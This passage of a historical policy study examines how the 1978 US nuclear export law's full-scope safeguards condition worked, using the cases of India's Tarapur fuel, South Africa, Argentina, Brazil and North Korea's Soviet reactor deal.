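The full-scope criterion is now in section 2157 of title 42 of the U.S. Code, *Additional export criterion and procedures*, in almost the same words as in 1978. The United States may not export nuclear material, reactors, or sensitive technology such as enrichment know-how to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless IAEA safeguards cover all of that state's peaceful nuclear activities "at the time of the export". The criterion applied to any application filed after 10 September 1979, eighteen months after the Act became law. It also applied to earlier applications if the first shipment would leave on or after 10 March 1980,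 two years after the signing. The delay gave governments time to negotiate and to order fuel under the old rules. Such orders could be valuable because a stockpile can keep a reactor running for a long time.

The Act made it American policy to "strongly encourage" ratification of the NPT, but Congress did not require buyers to join. When the State Department assessed an export, it could consider whether granting the licence would encourage the buyer to join, and count that as a reason to approve the sale.

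The criterion was also weaker than the safeguards duty in the treaty. An NPT member commits itself to inspection of every nuclear facility it builds in future. GAO points out that the American criterion required full-scope safeguards only at the time of export. A government could open its sites to inspectors, import several years' fuel and later build a new plant that it kept closed to them. It would then lose further American deliveries, but it would already have the fuel.

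The criterion did not cover some goods. According to McManus and Marshall, most reactor components, heavy water and nuclear-grade graphite needed only item safeguards and promises about their use and resale. A country that kept a site closed to inspectors could lose its supply of American fuel but still buy American spare parts for its reactor, provided officials found no threat to American security.

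### A fuel order from outside the treaty

Suppose that a country outside the NPT runs an American light-water reactor under an existing cooperation agreement. Inspectors visit the reactor, but the country also has a small home-built reprocessing plant that it keeps closed to them. An American company applies to send it fuel on 1 October 1979, three weeks too late to escape the full-scope criterion. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent agency, issues the licences. If each agency uses all the time it has and the president decides to help the buyer, the application goes through these steps:

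| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 October 1979 | The NRC receives the application and passes it to the State Department and four other agencies |
| 16 October | The agencies give the State Department their first views |
| 31 October | The State Department circulates a draft judgement on whether the export would harm American security |
| 10 November | The agencies reply in writing |
| 30 November | The State Department sends the NRC an agreed judgement, and the president waives the full-scope criterion |
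| 29 January 1980 | The NRC finds that the order meets all the other conditions and issues the licence, which goes to Congress |
| 29 March | The sixty-day review ends without a vote against the export, and the fuel can leave |

To waive the full-scope safeguards criterion, the president must determine that refusing the export would seriously damage American non-proliferation aims or otherwise endanger the country's defence and security. Congress then has sixty days to stop the shipment by a concurrent resolution, which both houses must pass but the president does not sign. Recesses of more than three days do not count towards the sixty days, so a two-week recess would extend the deadline by two weeks.

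If Congress does nothing, the full-scope criterion does not apply to the buyer for the next year, and the president has to send Congress only the first licence issued after that. In this example, later orders would need no congressional review until the end of March 1981. If Congress votes against the export, the country can get no more fuel, reactors or sensitive technology until a new Congress meets in January 1981. It can shorten the ban by opening its closed plant. The president can also ask Congress to reconsider because the country has made significant progress or because American foreign policy requires it.

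If the NRC refuses the licence because it doubts that the order meets one of the other conditions, it must publish its reasons and send the application to the president, who can authorise the export by executive order. He can also do so if the NRC has not decided within 120 days of receiving the State Department's judgement, although requests for more information or public proceedings can extend that deadline. In the example, he could authorise the export from 29 March 1980. Congress would again have sixty days to object, so the fuel could not leave before 28 May.

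GAO found that about 85 per cent of licences were for minor exports and were issued on time. It also found that most licences for major exports missed the deadlines, though the delays were shrinking. Licences for reactors and for the first loads of fuel for power reactors were among the slowest. A utility waiting for a first load may have a finished plant that cannot produce electricity.

The waiver made it harder to predict whether the United States would carry out its threat. In the earlier example, a buyer that would lose 30 by joining would hold out if it saw more than a 40 per cent chance of getting the fuel anyway. Suppose it now sees an 80 per cent chance of a presidential waiver and a 60 per cent chance that Congress will let the waiver stand. The combined chance of delivery is 48 per cent, so the buyer refuses to open its sites. If the chance of getting past Congress falls to 40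 per cent, the combined chance is 32 per cent and the buyer gives in. A lenient president could therefore still have some leverage if Congress was strict. But Congress needed a majority in both houses to stop a shipment, so the shipment's supporters had to prevent a majority in only one.

### Conduct that ended supply, and the terms of new agreements

Another part of the Act cut off exports to any non-nuclear-weapon state that exploded a nuclear device, ended or seriously violated IAEA safeguards, or worked on making weapons from nuclear material without making enough progress towards stopping. This applied even if the state accepted full-scope safeguards. Only conduct after the Act took effect counted, so India's 1974 test did not trigger the cut-off.

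The Act also covered other suppliers. Any country could lose American exports if it helped a non-nuclear-weapon state move towards a bomb, or if it made a new agreement to transfer reprocessing technology to such a state's control. West Germany's 1975 agreement with Brazil was exempt because it predated the Act. The president could waive these penalties as well, unless Congress objected. Under the U.S. Code, Congress now needs a joint resolution to block such a waiver. The president can veto that resolution, so Congress has less control over this waiver than it had in 1978.

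The Act listed nine requirements for new cooperation agreements. The most important for a country outside the NPT made full-scope safeguards a condition of continued supply. Safeguards on American goods had to last as long as the buyer had the goods, even if the agreement ended. The United States could demand the goods back if the buyer exploded a nuclear device or ended its safeguards.

Treaty members were more concerned about reprocessing. Most existing agreements gave the United States a veto over reprocessing American fuel. Under a new agreement, the veto would also cover fuel from another supplier if the buyer used it in an American reactor. The president could exempt an agreement from any of the nine requirements, but Congress could reject the agreement.

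### The attempt to rewrite old agreements

The Act required the president to start renegotiating existing agreements immediately to include the new terms. At the time, the United States had agreements with 25 countries and two organisations, the IAEA and Euratom. The administration began with partners likely to agree, hoping that early successes would help with the others.

GAO found that by January 1981 only Australia, Canada, Indonesia and the IAEA had revised agreements that had passed congressional review, and none of them was a major proliferation worry. Agreements with 17 countries and Euratom remained unchanged. Norway had finished its talks, and Sweden, Finland and Japan were still negotiating. Some governments did not want to give Washington more control over reprocessing, or first wanted to know how it would use the control it already had. Others were waiting to see what terms their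 neighbours got. Governments could delay because the Act set no deadline for renegotiation and, except for Euratom, no penalty for refusing.

The Act now required an American veto over reprocessing as a condition of exports, but Euratom's agreements did not provide one for all American fuel. Congress offered Euratom an exemption until March 1980 if it agreed within thirty days to renegotiate. Euratom refused, and American nuclear exports to it stopped. In July 1978 it agreed only to "discuss" the agreements, and kept reprocessing off the agenda until an international study of nuclear fuel had finished. The Carter administration accepted this, and exports resumed.

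The study, which Carter himself had proposed, ended in February 1980 and concluded that reprocessing and reusing plutonium was no riskier than the other ways of handling nuclear fuel. That month Carter extended Euratom's exemption by a year. Euratom got another year in February 1981, still without agreeing to negotiate.

Euratom's non-nuclear-weapon members had already joined the NPT, so the United States was demanding something the treaty did not require of them. They also had new enrichment suppliers in Europe, Urenco and Eurodif. GAO concluded that the episode "suggests that unilateral U.S. nuclear export bans may be of limited use". The episode is weaker evidence about countries that depended more on American fuel, and it provides little evidence about demands for full-scope safeguards. It does show that the United States would retreat quickly when a stoppage hurt relations with its allies.

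### The promise of assured fuel

Congress had tried to make the new conditions more acceptable by offering reliable supply. The Act committed the United States to having enough enrichment capacity for foreign customers and to processing their licences promptly. It also required the president to seek an international fuel authority that would supply countries with good non-proliferation policies. In the meantime, he was to propose a stockpile of low-enriched uranium sufficient to produce up to 100,000 megawatt-years of electricity, the output of a hundred large reactors running for a year.

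This offer came with stricter conditions than ordinary American exports. The president was to seek terms under which a non-nuclear-weapon state would get the fuel authority's help only if it accepted full-scope safeguards, made no nuclear explosives and built no new enrichment or reprocessing plants. It would also have to put any existing such plants under international management and inspection.

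The fuel authority still did not exist in 1981. American officials told GAO that other suppliers did not want to compete with an international seller, or to let buyers outvote them in running it. The officials now favoured a smaller reserve for emergencies. The IAEA had set up a committee to study the options, which did not expect to finish until mid-1983.

More American enrichment capacity was on the way, but it was no longer much of an incentive. The United States had stopped taking new orders in 1974 for almost four years, and foreign competitors had used the time to win customers. By 1981 American plants were running at about 40 per cent of capacity, and forecasters expected a world surplus by the middle of the decade, so foreign buyers had little reason to worry about a shortage. They doubted American supply mostly because export licences and permission to reprocess were slow and uncertain,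 which extra plants would not fix.

Carter had also offered in October 1977 to store limited amounts of foreign used fuel in the United States so that buyers would not need to reprocess it. Congress did not pass the legislation he requested, and by 1981 the United States had taken in no used fuel from foreign power reactors under the offer. European officials found it odd that the United States had made the offer without a plan for its own nuclear waste.

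### Three years of results

GAO published its evaluation in May 1981. Twelve more countries, including Egypt, Turkey and Indonesia, had ratified the NPT since the Act became law, and the widely predicted rush for enrichment and reprocessing plants had slowed somewhat. But Pakistan appeared to be seeking a nuclear explosive, India and South Africa still refused full-scope safeguards, and other suppliers had sold sensitive technology over American objections. GAO declined to attribute any of these developments to the Act, and found no apparent effect so far on the most worrying countries.

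The full-scope criterion could directly affect only a few countries. Apart from the nuclear-weapon states, only India, Israel, South Africa, Egypt and Spain were operating at least one facility without safeguards. By 1981 Spain and Egypt had agreed in principle to put all their facilities under safeguards.

Spain is perhaps the most likely case of this leverage working. American officials had been talking to Spain since March 1978 about what it would have to promise to keep receiving exports under its existing agreement. It moved towards full-scope safeguards during those talks, though the timing does not prove that the talks were the cause.

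Egypt and Israel were both negotiating new agreements with the United States. Egypt ratified the NPT in February 1981 and initialled a draft agreement at about the same time. Israel had initialled a draft in 1976, before the Act, but when the United States presented a revised version in May 1979, Israel replied that it did not want an agreement "at this time". GAO notes that Israel had an unsafeguarded facility thought able to produce 6 kilograms of plutonium a year, roughly enough for one bomb. Israel therefore had far more to lose than Egypt by opening its sites to inspection. That probably explains much of why their responses differed, although the two governments also had different security needs and relations with Washington.

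### Was Washington still a reliable supplier?

The most damaging complaint about the Act was that the United States had changed the terms of supply after its customers had bought their reactors. Nuclear power agreements could last forty years, and a utility could not easily switch to another type of reactor if fuel became harder to get. Foreign governments called the new conditions "unilateral" and "retroactive". West Germans still remembered that the United States had closed its enrichment order books in 1974, a decision they had considered capricious. Governments negotiating their first agreement worried that Congress could change the law again after they had signed.

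American officials answered that cooperation agreements generally set the conditions for trade without obliging the United States to deliver anything, and that it took on a legal duty to supply only through particular contracts and export licences. The Act also allowed cooperation under old agreements to continue. According to some American officials, twelve of the partners with unrevised agreements already had full-scope safeguards in practice and had given the United States control over resale or reprocessing, so the full-scope criterion changed little for most customers.

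This answer does not address the fear that the terms might change again. Buyers had reason for that fear, because the Act required the president to consider every year whether to add more export conditions. They also could not get a decision on reprocessing in advance, since American officials considered a request only once the buyer could show an immediate physical need.

Such doubts reduce a supplier's leverage even over buyers willing to comply. In the earlier example, the supply was worth 100 and the alternative 50. If the buyer sees a one in four chance that the supplier will later add terms the buyer cannot accept, leaving it with the alternative, the offer is worth only 87.5. The supplier's leverage falls from 50 to 37.5. A buyer that values staying outside the treaty at 40 would have accepted the offer without this doubt, but now refuses it.

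Nobody could measure how much trade the United States lost in this way. GAO drew on 24 companies for its study of the nuclear industry and heard that American policy had influenced some foreign decisions to buy elsewhere. It could not separate the Act's effect from the effects of prices, financing, reactor type and other parts of Carter's policy. Argentina, for instance, had recently chosen a West German heavy-water reactor and a Swiss heavy-water plant, but it had wanted to control its own fuel supply in any case.

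The auditors recommended keeping the full-scope criterion and continuing to seek better agreements, with more attention to what partners needed. They wanted Congress to drop the yearly review of export conditions and the yearly renewal of Euratom's exemption because these reminded customers that their supply was uncertain and gave the United States no extra control. They advised against repealing the order to renegotiate agreements, partly because another sudden change might confirm the impression that American policy was unpredictable.

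## India, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil under the new rule

The full-scope criterion of 1978 mattered most to a few countries that intended to keep some of their plants closed to inspectors. India had exploded a nuclear device, South Africa was secretly working on one, and Argentina and Brazil were rivals that each wanted to make their own nuclear fuel. All four refused full-scope safeguards and NPT membership when the United States made supply depend on them. South Africa, Argentina and Brazil joined the treaty in the 1990s, but India never has.

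### Fuel for Tarapur

The Tarapur power station near Bombay has two American light-water reactors and in the 1970s was the only one in India that needed enriched uranium. Under a 1963 agreement, the United States would supply the station's fuel for thirty years, and India would use no other country's enriched uranium there until 1993. P. V. Narasimha Rao, India's foreign minister, described these terms to the lower house of parliament in a debate recorded in the Lok Sabha's *Reported Decision of United States Government to Terminate Nuclear Fuel Supply Agreement* (1981). By September 1978, about halfway through the agreement, India had received only a third of the enriched uranium due to it.

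American officials usually answered complaints about the 1978 Act by saying that cooperation agreements did not oblige them to deliver anything. Rao argued that the 1963 agreement with India did, and that India had given up the right to buy elsewhere in return. He argued that the Act could not change that earlier promise.

Carter had already overruled the Nuclear Regulatory Commission once, in April 1978, to send India about eight tonnes of fuel, according to ThePrint. In March 1979 the commission itself approved a shipment. Commissioner John Ahearne voted for it because he thought Prime Minister Morarji Desai had turned India away from nuclear weapons. By the following spring Desai was out of office, and Indira Gandhi, who had won the January 1980 election, would not rule out more "peaceful nuclear experiments". India had two more fuel orders pending, each for nearly twenty tonnes.

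The State Department wanted to fill both of India's orders. It argued that the full-scope criterion did not apply, because India had ordered before the cut-off of September 1979 and could reasonably have expected the first deliveries before March 1980. The commission replied that Congress had wanted a firm cut-off, a "guillotine". On the department's reading, an order could stay exempt for years simply because officials were slow to process it. In May 1980 the commission voted four to none against issuing the licences and passed the decision to Carter. *Correction Notice to SECY-80-238, Proposed Exports of Fuel and Components to Tarapur*, circulated by Shea (1980), includes the commission's order.

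The commission also declined to license spare parts because of unusual features of the Indian agreement. Most buyers could still get such parts with item safeguards. General Electric, which made the parts, had complained in January that Tarapur had no spare left for one type of neutron detector and needed to replace two of these detectors by the end of February.

One commissioner, Victor Gilinsky, warned that other countries would quickly ask for exemptions if India got one. He said Tarapur had enough fuel to run until early 1983, so it could have kept operating for more than two years after a refusal. But India had said that if American supply stopped, it would consider itself free to reprocess the 200 tons of used fuel it was holding. That fuel contained more than a ton of plutonium, which India had not promised to keep out of explosives.

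This counter-threat gave the United States a reason not to carry out its own threat. Carter (1980) authorised both orders on 19 June in *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India*. One reason he gave was that delivery would keep American controls on the used fuel and deny India the excuse that Washington had broken the agreement. He also wanted better relations with India after the revolution in Iran and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. He insisted that he was setting no precedent because, in his view, the orders fell within the grace period.

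### Two votes in the Senate

Congress could still stop the shipments if both houses voted against them. The foreign affairs committees of both houses voted against them on 10 September. That day Edmund Muskie, the secretary of state, promised Frank Church, the chairman of the Senate committee, in writing that the administration would hold back the second shipment until Tarapur needed it, consult Congress before sending it, and cancel it if India exploded another device (note to Muskie, 1980, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in India*).

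The House rejected the sale to India by 298 votes to 97, according to *Sale of Nuclear Fuel to India* (1980), a scorecard kept by LCV, an environmental lobby. The Senate motion to block the sale failed by 46 votes to 48, according to Voteview's *96th Congress > Senate > Vote 948* (1980), and would have passed if two senators had changed sides.

India received the first shipment but not the second. In April 1981 American officials told an Indian delegation that US law left no prospect of further fuel shipments, and suggested ending the agreement amicably. India applied for another shipment that September. The commission did not reject the application until December 1986, in a letter from one of its officials (Peterson, 1986). By then India had been using French fuel for three years.

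### France takes over

In July 1982 the Reagan administration proposed that France replace the United States as Tarapur's fuel supplier and that the 1963 agreement otherwise stay as it was. In the Rajya Sabha's *Supply of Nuclear fuel for the Tarapur Atomic Power Plant* (1982), Rao told the upper house that India had agreed because it wanted the fuel and no change in the terms. Some members doubted that France would deliver. One pointed out that India had been waiting six to eight years for French fuel for a different reactor.

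France soon accepted that India could reprocess the fuel, which the United States had disputed, but it wanted some safeguards to continue after the agreement expired in 1993. Rao said India would not accept this from France any more than it had from the United States. The two governments overcame the disagreement, and French fuel arrived in May 1983. That summer the United States also promised to supply safety-related parts if India could not find them elsewhere, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Shultz pledges India parts for A-unit if it needs them* (1983).

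India's refusal had mainly hurt its electricity supply. A member of India's upper house said that Tarapur was running at 40 to 50 per cent of capacity, and an editorial of the time, *Making A Mess* (Girilal Jain Archive), linked the low output to the need for fuel. But India had not opened any of its uninspected plants to inspectors.

India's loss from joining, C, would have been very high, because it would have given up both its closed plants and the option of another explosion. The leverage, V − O, was the value of keeping one power station fully supplied. Washington then reduced even that leverage by finding India another supplier. I think it had given up on full-scope safeguards and now mainly wanted to keep controls on the used fuel and end a quarrel with a country it needed.

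France eventually made the same demand. According to an undated article reposted by Sikh Heritage Education, France told India that it would send no fuel after 1993 unless India opened all its nuclear facilities. Indian officials said they would have to run Tarapur on fuel containing their own plutonium. India still did not open its plants, and in 2008 the suppliers exempted India from their common rule.

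### Koeberg or the enrichment plant

South Africa had plenty of uranium but at first could not enrich it. In 1974 the United States contracted to enrich fuel for two reactors that a French company would build at Koeberg, near Cape Town, with deliveries starting in 1981. The United States had also supplied highly enriched uranium for SAFARI-1, a small research reactor. But South Africa was building its own enrichment plant at Valindaba. It started the first stages in 1974 and refused to admit inspectors, according to the Wilson Center's *Advance Warning Reagan and South Africas Nuclear Testing Promise*.

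By 1977 the United States had stopped sending fuel for SAFARI-1. In August of that year Soviet intelligence found what looked like a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert, and American intelligence confirmed the find. The United States then offered to supply fuel for both Koeberg and SAFARI-1, and to block any United Nations embargo on nuclear trade with South Africa, if South Africa joined the NPT and accepted full-scope safeguards.

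South African officials went to Washington in November 1978 to ask what the new Act meant for them. According to the report four of them sent home, *Matters Arising from the South African-American Talks held in Washington* (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1978), the Americans said plainly that they would not consider any application for fuel until South Africa joined the treaty. The Act required only full-scope safeguards, according to the Wilson Center's *How the Carter Administration Pursued Non-Proliferation Policies*, so the American negotiators were asking for more than the law required.

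The South African ambassador, Donald Sole, told the delegation that their government had to weigh Koeberg against the secrecy of Valindaba. If Koeberg mattered more, the government should seriously consider joining the treaty, unless it had another supplier. Sole came very close to stating the bargaining condition outright. The delegation was split. Officials from Eskom, the state electricity company, wanted to join to get the fuel, while those from the Atomic Energy Board resisted because of Valindaba.

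The Americans weakened their offer by admitting that membership would not guarantee a licence. In the earlier invented example, the supply was worth 100, the alternative was worth 50, and the drawbacks of joining subtracted 30. If joining brings only an even chance of getting the supply, joining is worth 45, and the buyer does better by staying out and taking the alternative at 50. Sole suggested that South Africa might join on condition that it could leave if the fuel did not come, and that it might also ask for modern weapons.

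The four officials' simpler idea was to keep talking if their government could not decide. If the Americans believed South Africa might still join the treaty, they would be less likely to press other suppliers, such as France, to refuse it.

### The French offer and the fuel South Africa found

France wanted the reactors it was building in South Africa to start on time, partly because it would not get full payment until they were running. In 1980 it offered South Africa two or three years' supply of fuel in return for treaty membership and full-scope safeguards, on condition that the United States helped France veto any United Nations embargo that would interrupt the deal. *South African Nuclear Problem* (Christopher and Nimetz, 1980) records an argument within the State Department about how to answer France. Supporters of the deal warned that American and French leverage would shrink as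 the reactors neared completion and as South Africa enlarged its Valindaba enrichment plant.

The department's Africa specialists objected that the treaty would come too late, because South Africa could already make weapons-grade uranium and, as a member, could legally continue to do so under inspection. They also argued that African governments would see the deal as a cover for a bomb programme. The American ambassador to the United Nations wanted South Africa first to stop making highly enriched uranium and to let Namibia, which it occupied, become independent. On 27 September Warren Christopher, the deputy secretary of state, sent the memorandum back for more study. Koeberg's fuel had to go into fabrication around the end of the year if the reactor was to start in 1982.

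The 1974 contract also required South Africa to take delivery of the fuel at the American enrichment plant on schedule or risk a penalty, even though the United States would not let it take the fuel home. South Africa had paid $7 million in advance. A summary of the South African foreign ministry's *Directive for Discussions of Nuclear Matters with United States Authorities* (1981) shows that in March 1981 the government was still worried about fuel for Koeberg and SAFARI-1, and was offering to respect the principles and spirit of the NPT without joining it.

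American newspapers reported in April 1981 that South Africa was running a reactor on uranium it had enriched itself, and in November that it had got round the American effort to deny it fuel. The following spring they reported that American firms had helped. The Koeberg nuclear plant started up in April 1984, according to Engineering News' *Koeberg contract and SA’s covert nuclear arms programme*, more than a year late. The fuel problem may have caused the delay, but so may an anti-apartheid saboteur's bombing of the unfinished plant in December 1982.

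South Africa went on to build six bombs, each with about 55 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. It gave up the programme in late 1989, dismantled the bombs and joined the NPT in July 1991.

### Why South Africa joined in 1991

Fuel denial poorly explains why South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. The country needed fuel most urgently in 1980 and 1981, when its two reactors at Koeberg were nearly finished and had no fuel, but it refused to join then. By 1991 Koeberg had been running for seven years.

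The end of the regional war fits South Africa's decision much better. According to NTI's *South Africa Nuclear Overview*, President F. W. de Klerk said in 1993 that the bombs had been a deterrent against a Soviet threat in the region. In December 1988 Cuba had agreed to withdraw its troops from Angola, and South Africa had agreed to Namibia's independence. The historian van Wyk notes that the decision to disarm coincided with the withdrawal of Soviet support from southern Africa. The bomb no longer served its stated purpose, so South Africa had much less to lose by joining the treaty.

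De Klerk was also preparing to negotiate an end to white rule. His government may not have wanted to leave nuclear weapons to its successors, though it was unlikely to give that as a reason. The role of the wider trade and financial sanctions is harder to judge. They hurt South Africa far more than the loss of reactor fuel, and the United States lifted many of its own on 10 July 1991, the day South Africa joined the treaty. But treaty membership was not among the conditions Congress had set for lifting them. The government was trying to restore normal trade with other countries, and joining the treaty was one of several things it had to do.

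I think the end of the war mattered most to South Africa's decision, followed by the political transition, and that sanctions made both more appealing. The American condition may still have affected the form of the decision. South Africa could have dismantled its bombs quietly and stayed outside the treaty, but it had known for thirteen years that nuclear trade with the United States required membership.

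The argument over fuel-making also continued after South Africa joined the treaty. In December 2022 the United States suspended an export licence for components of Koeberg's fuel because South Africa insisted on its right to make its own fuel in future, according to Daily Maverick's *A new look into why the US blocked exports of nuclear fuel* (2023).

### Brazil and Argentina

Brazil bought its first power reactor, Angra 1, from the American company Westinghouse in the early 1970s and expected the United States to supply fuel for it and for later reactors. In 1974 the United States stopped accepting new orders for enrichment, which left the later reactors' fuel supply uncertain. In June 1975 Brazil signed the agreement with West Germany that had worried Congress. It covered up to eight reactors and plants for enrichment and reprocessing.

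Early in 1977 the Carter administration pressed West Germany and Brazil to drop the enrichment and reprocessing plants from their nuclear deal, and both refused. West Germany's reactor industry badly needed the order. Cleary, who includes the sale among his four cases, blames the mixed American record partly on Washington's failure to put non-proliferation consistently ahead of its other interests. He also thinks that a country's decision to make its own fuel usually depends more on its security, prestige and industry than on American diplomacy.

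After the Act took effect, the United States would not send fuel for Brazil's Angra 1 reactor without full-scope safeguards. It kept this rule but eased the effect on the buyer, as it also did with India. In 1981 it let Brazil buy fuel from Europe without paying a penalty under the American contract.

The German programme did not give Brazil much independence. Brazil started only two of the eight reactors, and the German enrichment method never worked well enough for commercial use. A secret programme led by the navy, which began in the late 1970s and used centrifuges, did succeed. It was outside the German agreement, so no inspectors saw it. Brazil announced in 1987 that it could enrich uranium.

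Argentina had little to fear from an American fuel cut-off, because it had chosen heavy-water power reactors and mined its own uranium. It bought its first reactor from West Germany and its second from Canada. For the third, Canada's bid was cheaper, but Canada wanted full-scope safeguards. Argentina chose West Germany, which did not ask for them. The United States could still withhold enriched uranium for research reactors, and did so in the late 1970s. In November 1983 Argentina revealed that it had secretly built an enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia, and its officials said it had done so because of the American cut-off.

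Argentina and Brazil could each see the other getting closer to a bomb. They began to improve relations under military rule, settling a dispute over dams on the Paraná river in 1979 and signing a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980. Argentina returned to civilian government in 1983 and Brazil in 1985. The new presidents then visited each other's secret enrichment plants, which probably reassured each side more than any promise to Washington could have.

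In 1991 Argentina and Brazil set up a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear material, and later that year they signed a full-scope safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

### Civilian government and German supply

The strongest evidence that supplier pressure influenced Argentina and Brazil comes from 1990, when West Germany announced that it would require full-scope safeguards for new nuclear exports and gave customers with existing contracts five years to comply. Both countries had unfinished German reactors. West Germany had been their main alternative to American supply, and its new policy made that alternative much less attractive. Argentina and Brazil signed the safeguards agreement the following year.

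But the mutual visits had started in 1987, and the generals' agreement was even older. I therefore think inspection became acceptable mostly because of rapprochement and civilian government, while German policy partly explains the timing and the IAEA's involvement. Without the German deadline, the two countries might have settled for inspecting each other.

Supply conditions do much less to explain why Argentina and Brazil finally joined the NPT. Once their full-scope agreement took effect in 1994, both countries met the American and German criteria without belonging to the treaty. Argentina joined within a year, but Brazil took more than four years. Brazil had always objected to the treaty's division between countries that may have nuclear weapons and countries that may not, and no supplier was offering it much to overcome that objection. It joined when its government decided that staying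 out was hurting its reputation.

### Did denial make buyers self-sufficient?

Critics had predicted in 1977 that the Act would push customers into making their own fuel. Spurgeon Keeny, deputy director of the American arms control agency, told the Senate that a lack of confidence in American supply might drive customers to "indigenous" enrichment and reprocessing. The South African delegation quoted him in its report home as a sign of how nervous the Americans were.

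Using the same invented numbers, suppose that joining would leave a buyer 60 worse off, so it refuses, and that its alternative is worth 50. Building a plant for 20 would raise the alternative's value to 80, leaving the buyer with 60 rather than 50. The buyer would have had no reason to build if it could have bought the supply freely.

The plant also changes later bargaining. Suppose a new government cares less about staying out, and the cost of joining falls to 30. Without the plant it would join, because joining is worth 70 and staying out is worth 50. With the plant already paid for, it stays out, because staying out is now worth 80. The supplier has used up its leverage on the old government and has little left for the new one. If the plant had cost 40, though, the buyer would not have built it, and denial would have hurt until the buyer gave in or found another seller. So the argument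 depends on how cheaply the buyer can replace what it loses.

Argentina is the best example, because its military government started the Pilcaniyeu plant after the cut-off and gave the cut-off as its reason. But rivalry with Brazil gave the generals another motive, which they had less interest in publicizing.

The dates fit the other countries less well. South Africa was running part of its enrichment plant in 1974, before the United States withheld anything, and India had separated the plutonium for its test by then. In both cases, a plant closed to inspectors prompted the denial, so the denial cannot have caused it. Denial then gave both countries more civilian uses for those plants. South Africa used its own uranium in SAFARI-1, and India planned to use its own plutonium as fuel at Tarapur. Brazil turned to West Germany in 1975 partly because of doubts about American fuel supplies, but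 those doubts came from a shortage of enrichment capacity and had nothing to do with the treaty.

There is little evidence that withholding fuel delayed any country's weapons. The fuel in dispute was for power stations and research reactors, and South Africa and India made their weapons material elsewhere. The denial meant that they lost electricity and money and spent time looking for other sellers. Refusing to sell enrichment and reprocessing technology may have caused more delay, since South Africa, Argentina and Brazil had to develop much of their enrichment technology themselves. But that refusal did not depend on the full-scope criterion. All three countries had learned to enrich uranium by the time they accepted full inspection in the 1990s.

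## Soviet reactors and North Korea's accession, 1985 to 2003

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 12 December 1985. Two weeks later, its premier and his Soviet counterpart agreed to build a nuclear power plant in North Korea, according to *North Korean Premier Signs Kremlin Accord*, a Reuters report in the Los Angeles Times. Many writers have concluded that the Soviet Union made joining the treaty a condition of supplying the plant. If so, both sides were disappointed. North Korea kept inspectors away from its most important sites for more than six years, and the Soviet Union never built the reactors.

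### How Moscow chose its customers

The Soviet Union wanted other countries to join the treaty, but it did not sell only to members. *North Korea's Efforts to Acquire Nuclear Technology and Nuclear Weapons*, by Szalontai and Radchenko, collects Hungarian and Russian records of Soviet dealings with allies. In August 1978 officials from communist countries generally agreed that treaty members should get preference in technical assistance. That year the Soviets refused to supply fuel for a research reactor that Hungary planned to build in Algeria unless Algeria signed the treaty. Algeria had still not joined in 1985, when it attended a treaty conference as an observer, according to the CIA's *The 1985 NPT Review Conference* (1986).

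Libya may be an earlier case, since it ratified the treaty in 1975 and then received a Soviet research reactor. That sequence alone does not show that Moscow made ratification a condition for supplying the reactor.

For power reactors, loyalty to Moscow seems to have mattered at least as much as joining the treaty. In 1976 the Soviet Union agreed to build two 440-megawatt reactors in Cuba, which refused to sign. Moscow turned down Vietnam in 1983, a year after Vietnam had joined. Romania ratified the treaty in 1970 but quarrelled with Moscow, and got a Soviet contract only in 1982, after it had found Canadian help. Moscow could overlook the treaty with a loyal customer because its reactors for Eastern Europe were light-water reactors that ran on Soviet fuel.

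### What North Korea had and what it wanted

In 1965 the Soviet Union delivered a small research reactor to Yongbyon, north of Pyongyang. The IAEA inspected it from 1977 under item safeguards. North Korea (DPRK) began building its own reactor at Yongbyon in 1979, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002). This reactor started up in 1986 and produced only 5 megawatts of electricity, but it used graphite and natural uranium, which North Korea mined, and it resembled the reactors that had made the plutonium for Britain's first warheads.

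North Korea therefore did not need Soviet help to make plutonium. It wanted a large power station and had been asking for one since 1967. The country was short of energy, and its leaders did not want to fall behind South Korea.

Moscow refused for years to supply a nuclear plant, partly for military reasons. North Korean negotiators hurt their country's case. In early 1976, while a deputy premier was aggressively demanding a plant, two North Korean diplomats claimed that their country already had nuclear weapons. North Korea also opposed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Soviet officials asked whether it would like Japan to have nuclear weapons, but this did not change its position.

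North Korea had few other possible suppliers. Czechoslovakia and East Germany turned it down, and in 1983 the Hungarian foreign ministry suggested that it ask Moscow. Joining the treaty would probably not have opened the Western market either. CIA analysts noted in 1986 that Western suppliers had rejected Libya and Iran, although both were members, because the suppliers distrusted their commitments. North Korea's outside option, O, was therefore poor, and the Soviet Union had a great deal of leverage if it was willing to sell.

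The Soviet Union became willing to supply reactors around 1984, when it was increasingly isolated and wanted better relations with North Korea. It also began supplying modern fighter aircraft. Szalontai and Radchenko suggest another motive. North Korea was learning to build nuclear plants by itself, and Moscow may have thought it would have more influence if it helped.

### The terms of the Soviet deal

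A Soviet planning delegation visited Pyongyang from 4 to 12 February 1985. The Hungarian ambassador, János Taraba, described the talks in a cable, *Report, Embassy of Hungary in North Korea to the Hungarian Foreign Ministry* (1985), published by the Wilson Center Digital Archive. According to Taraba, the two sides had practically reached a preliminary agreement, based on an earlier one that he did not describe.

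The Soviet Union would lend $2 billion and North Korea would contribute the same amount. North Korea wanted to pay 2 per cent interest and the Soviets wanted 4 to 6 per cent, a difference of $40 million to $80 million a year on the full loan. Soviet experts would build the reactor and supervise its operation for five years. The Soviet Union would also supply enriched uranium, at least at first. North Korea wanted the plant finished in five years, while the Soviet side expected it to take ten to twelve.

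North Korea accepted IAEA inspection of the new plant. This was an ordinary item-safeguards condition, and it would have left the reactor at Yongbyon closed to inspectors. Taraba did not mention the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

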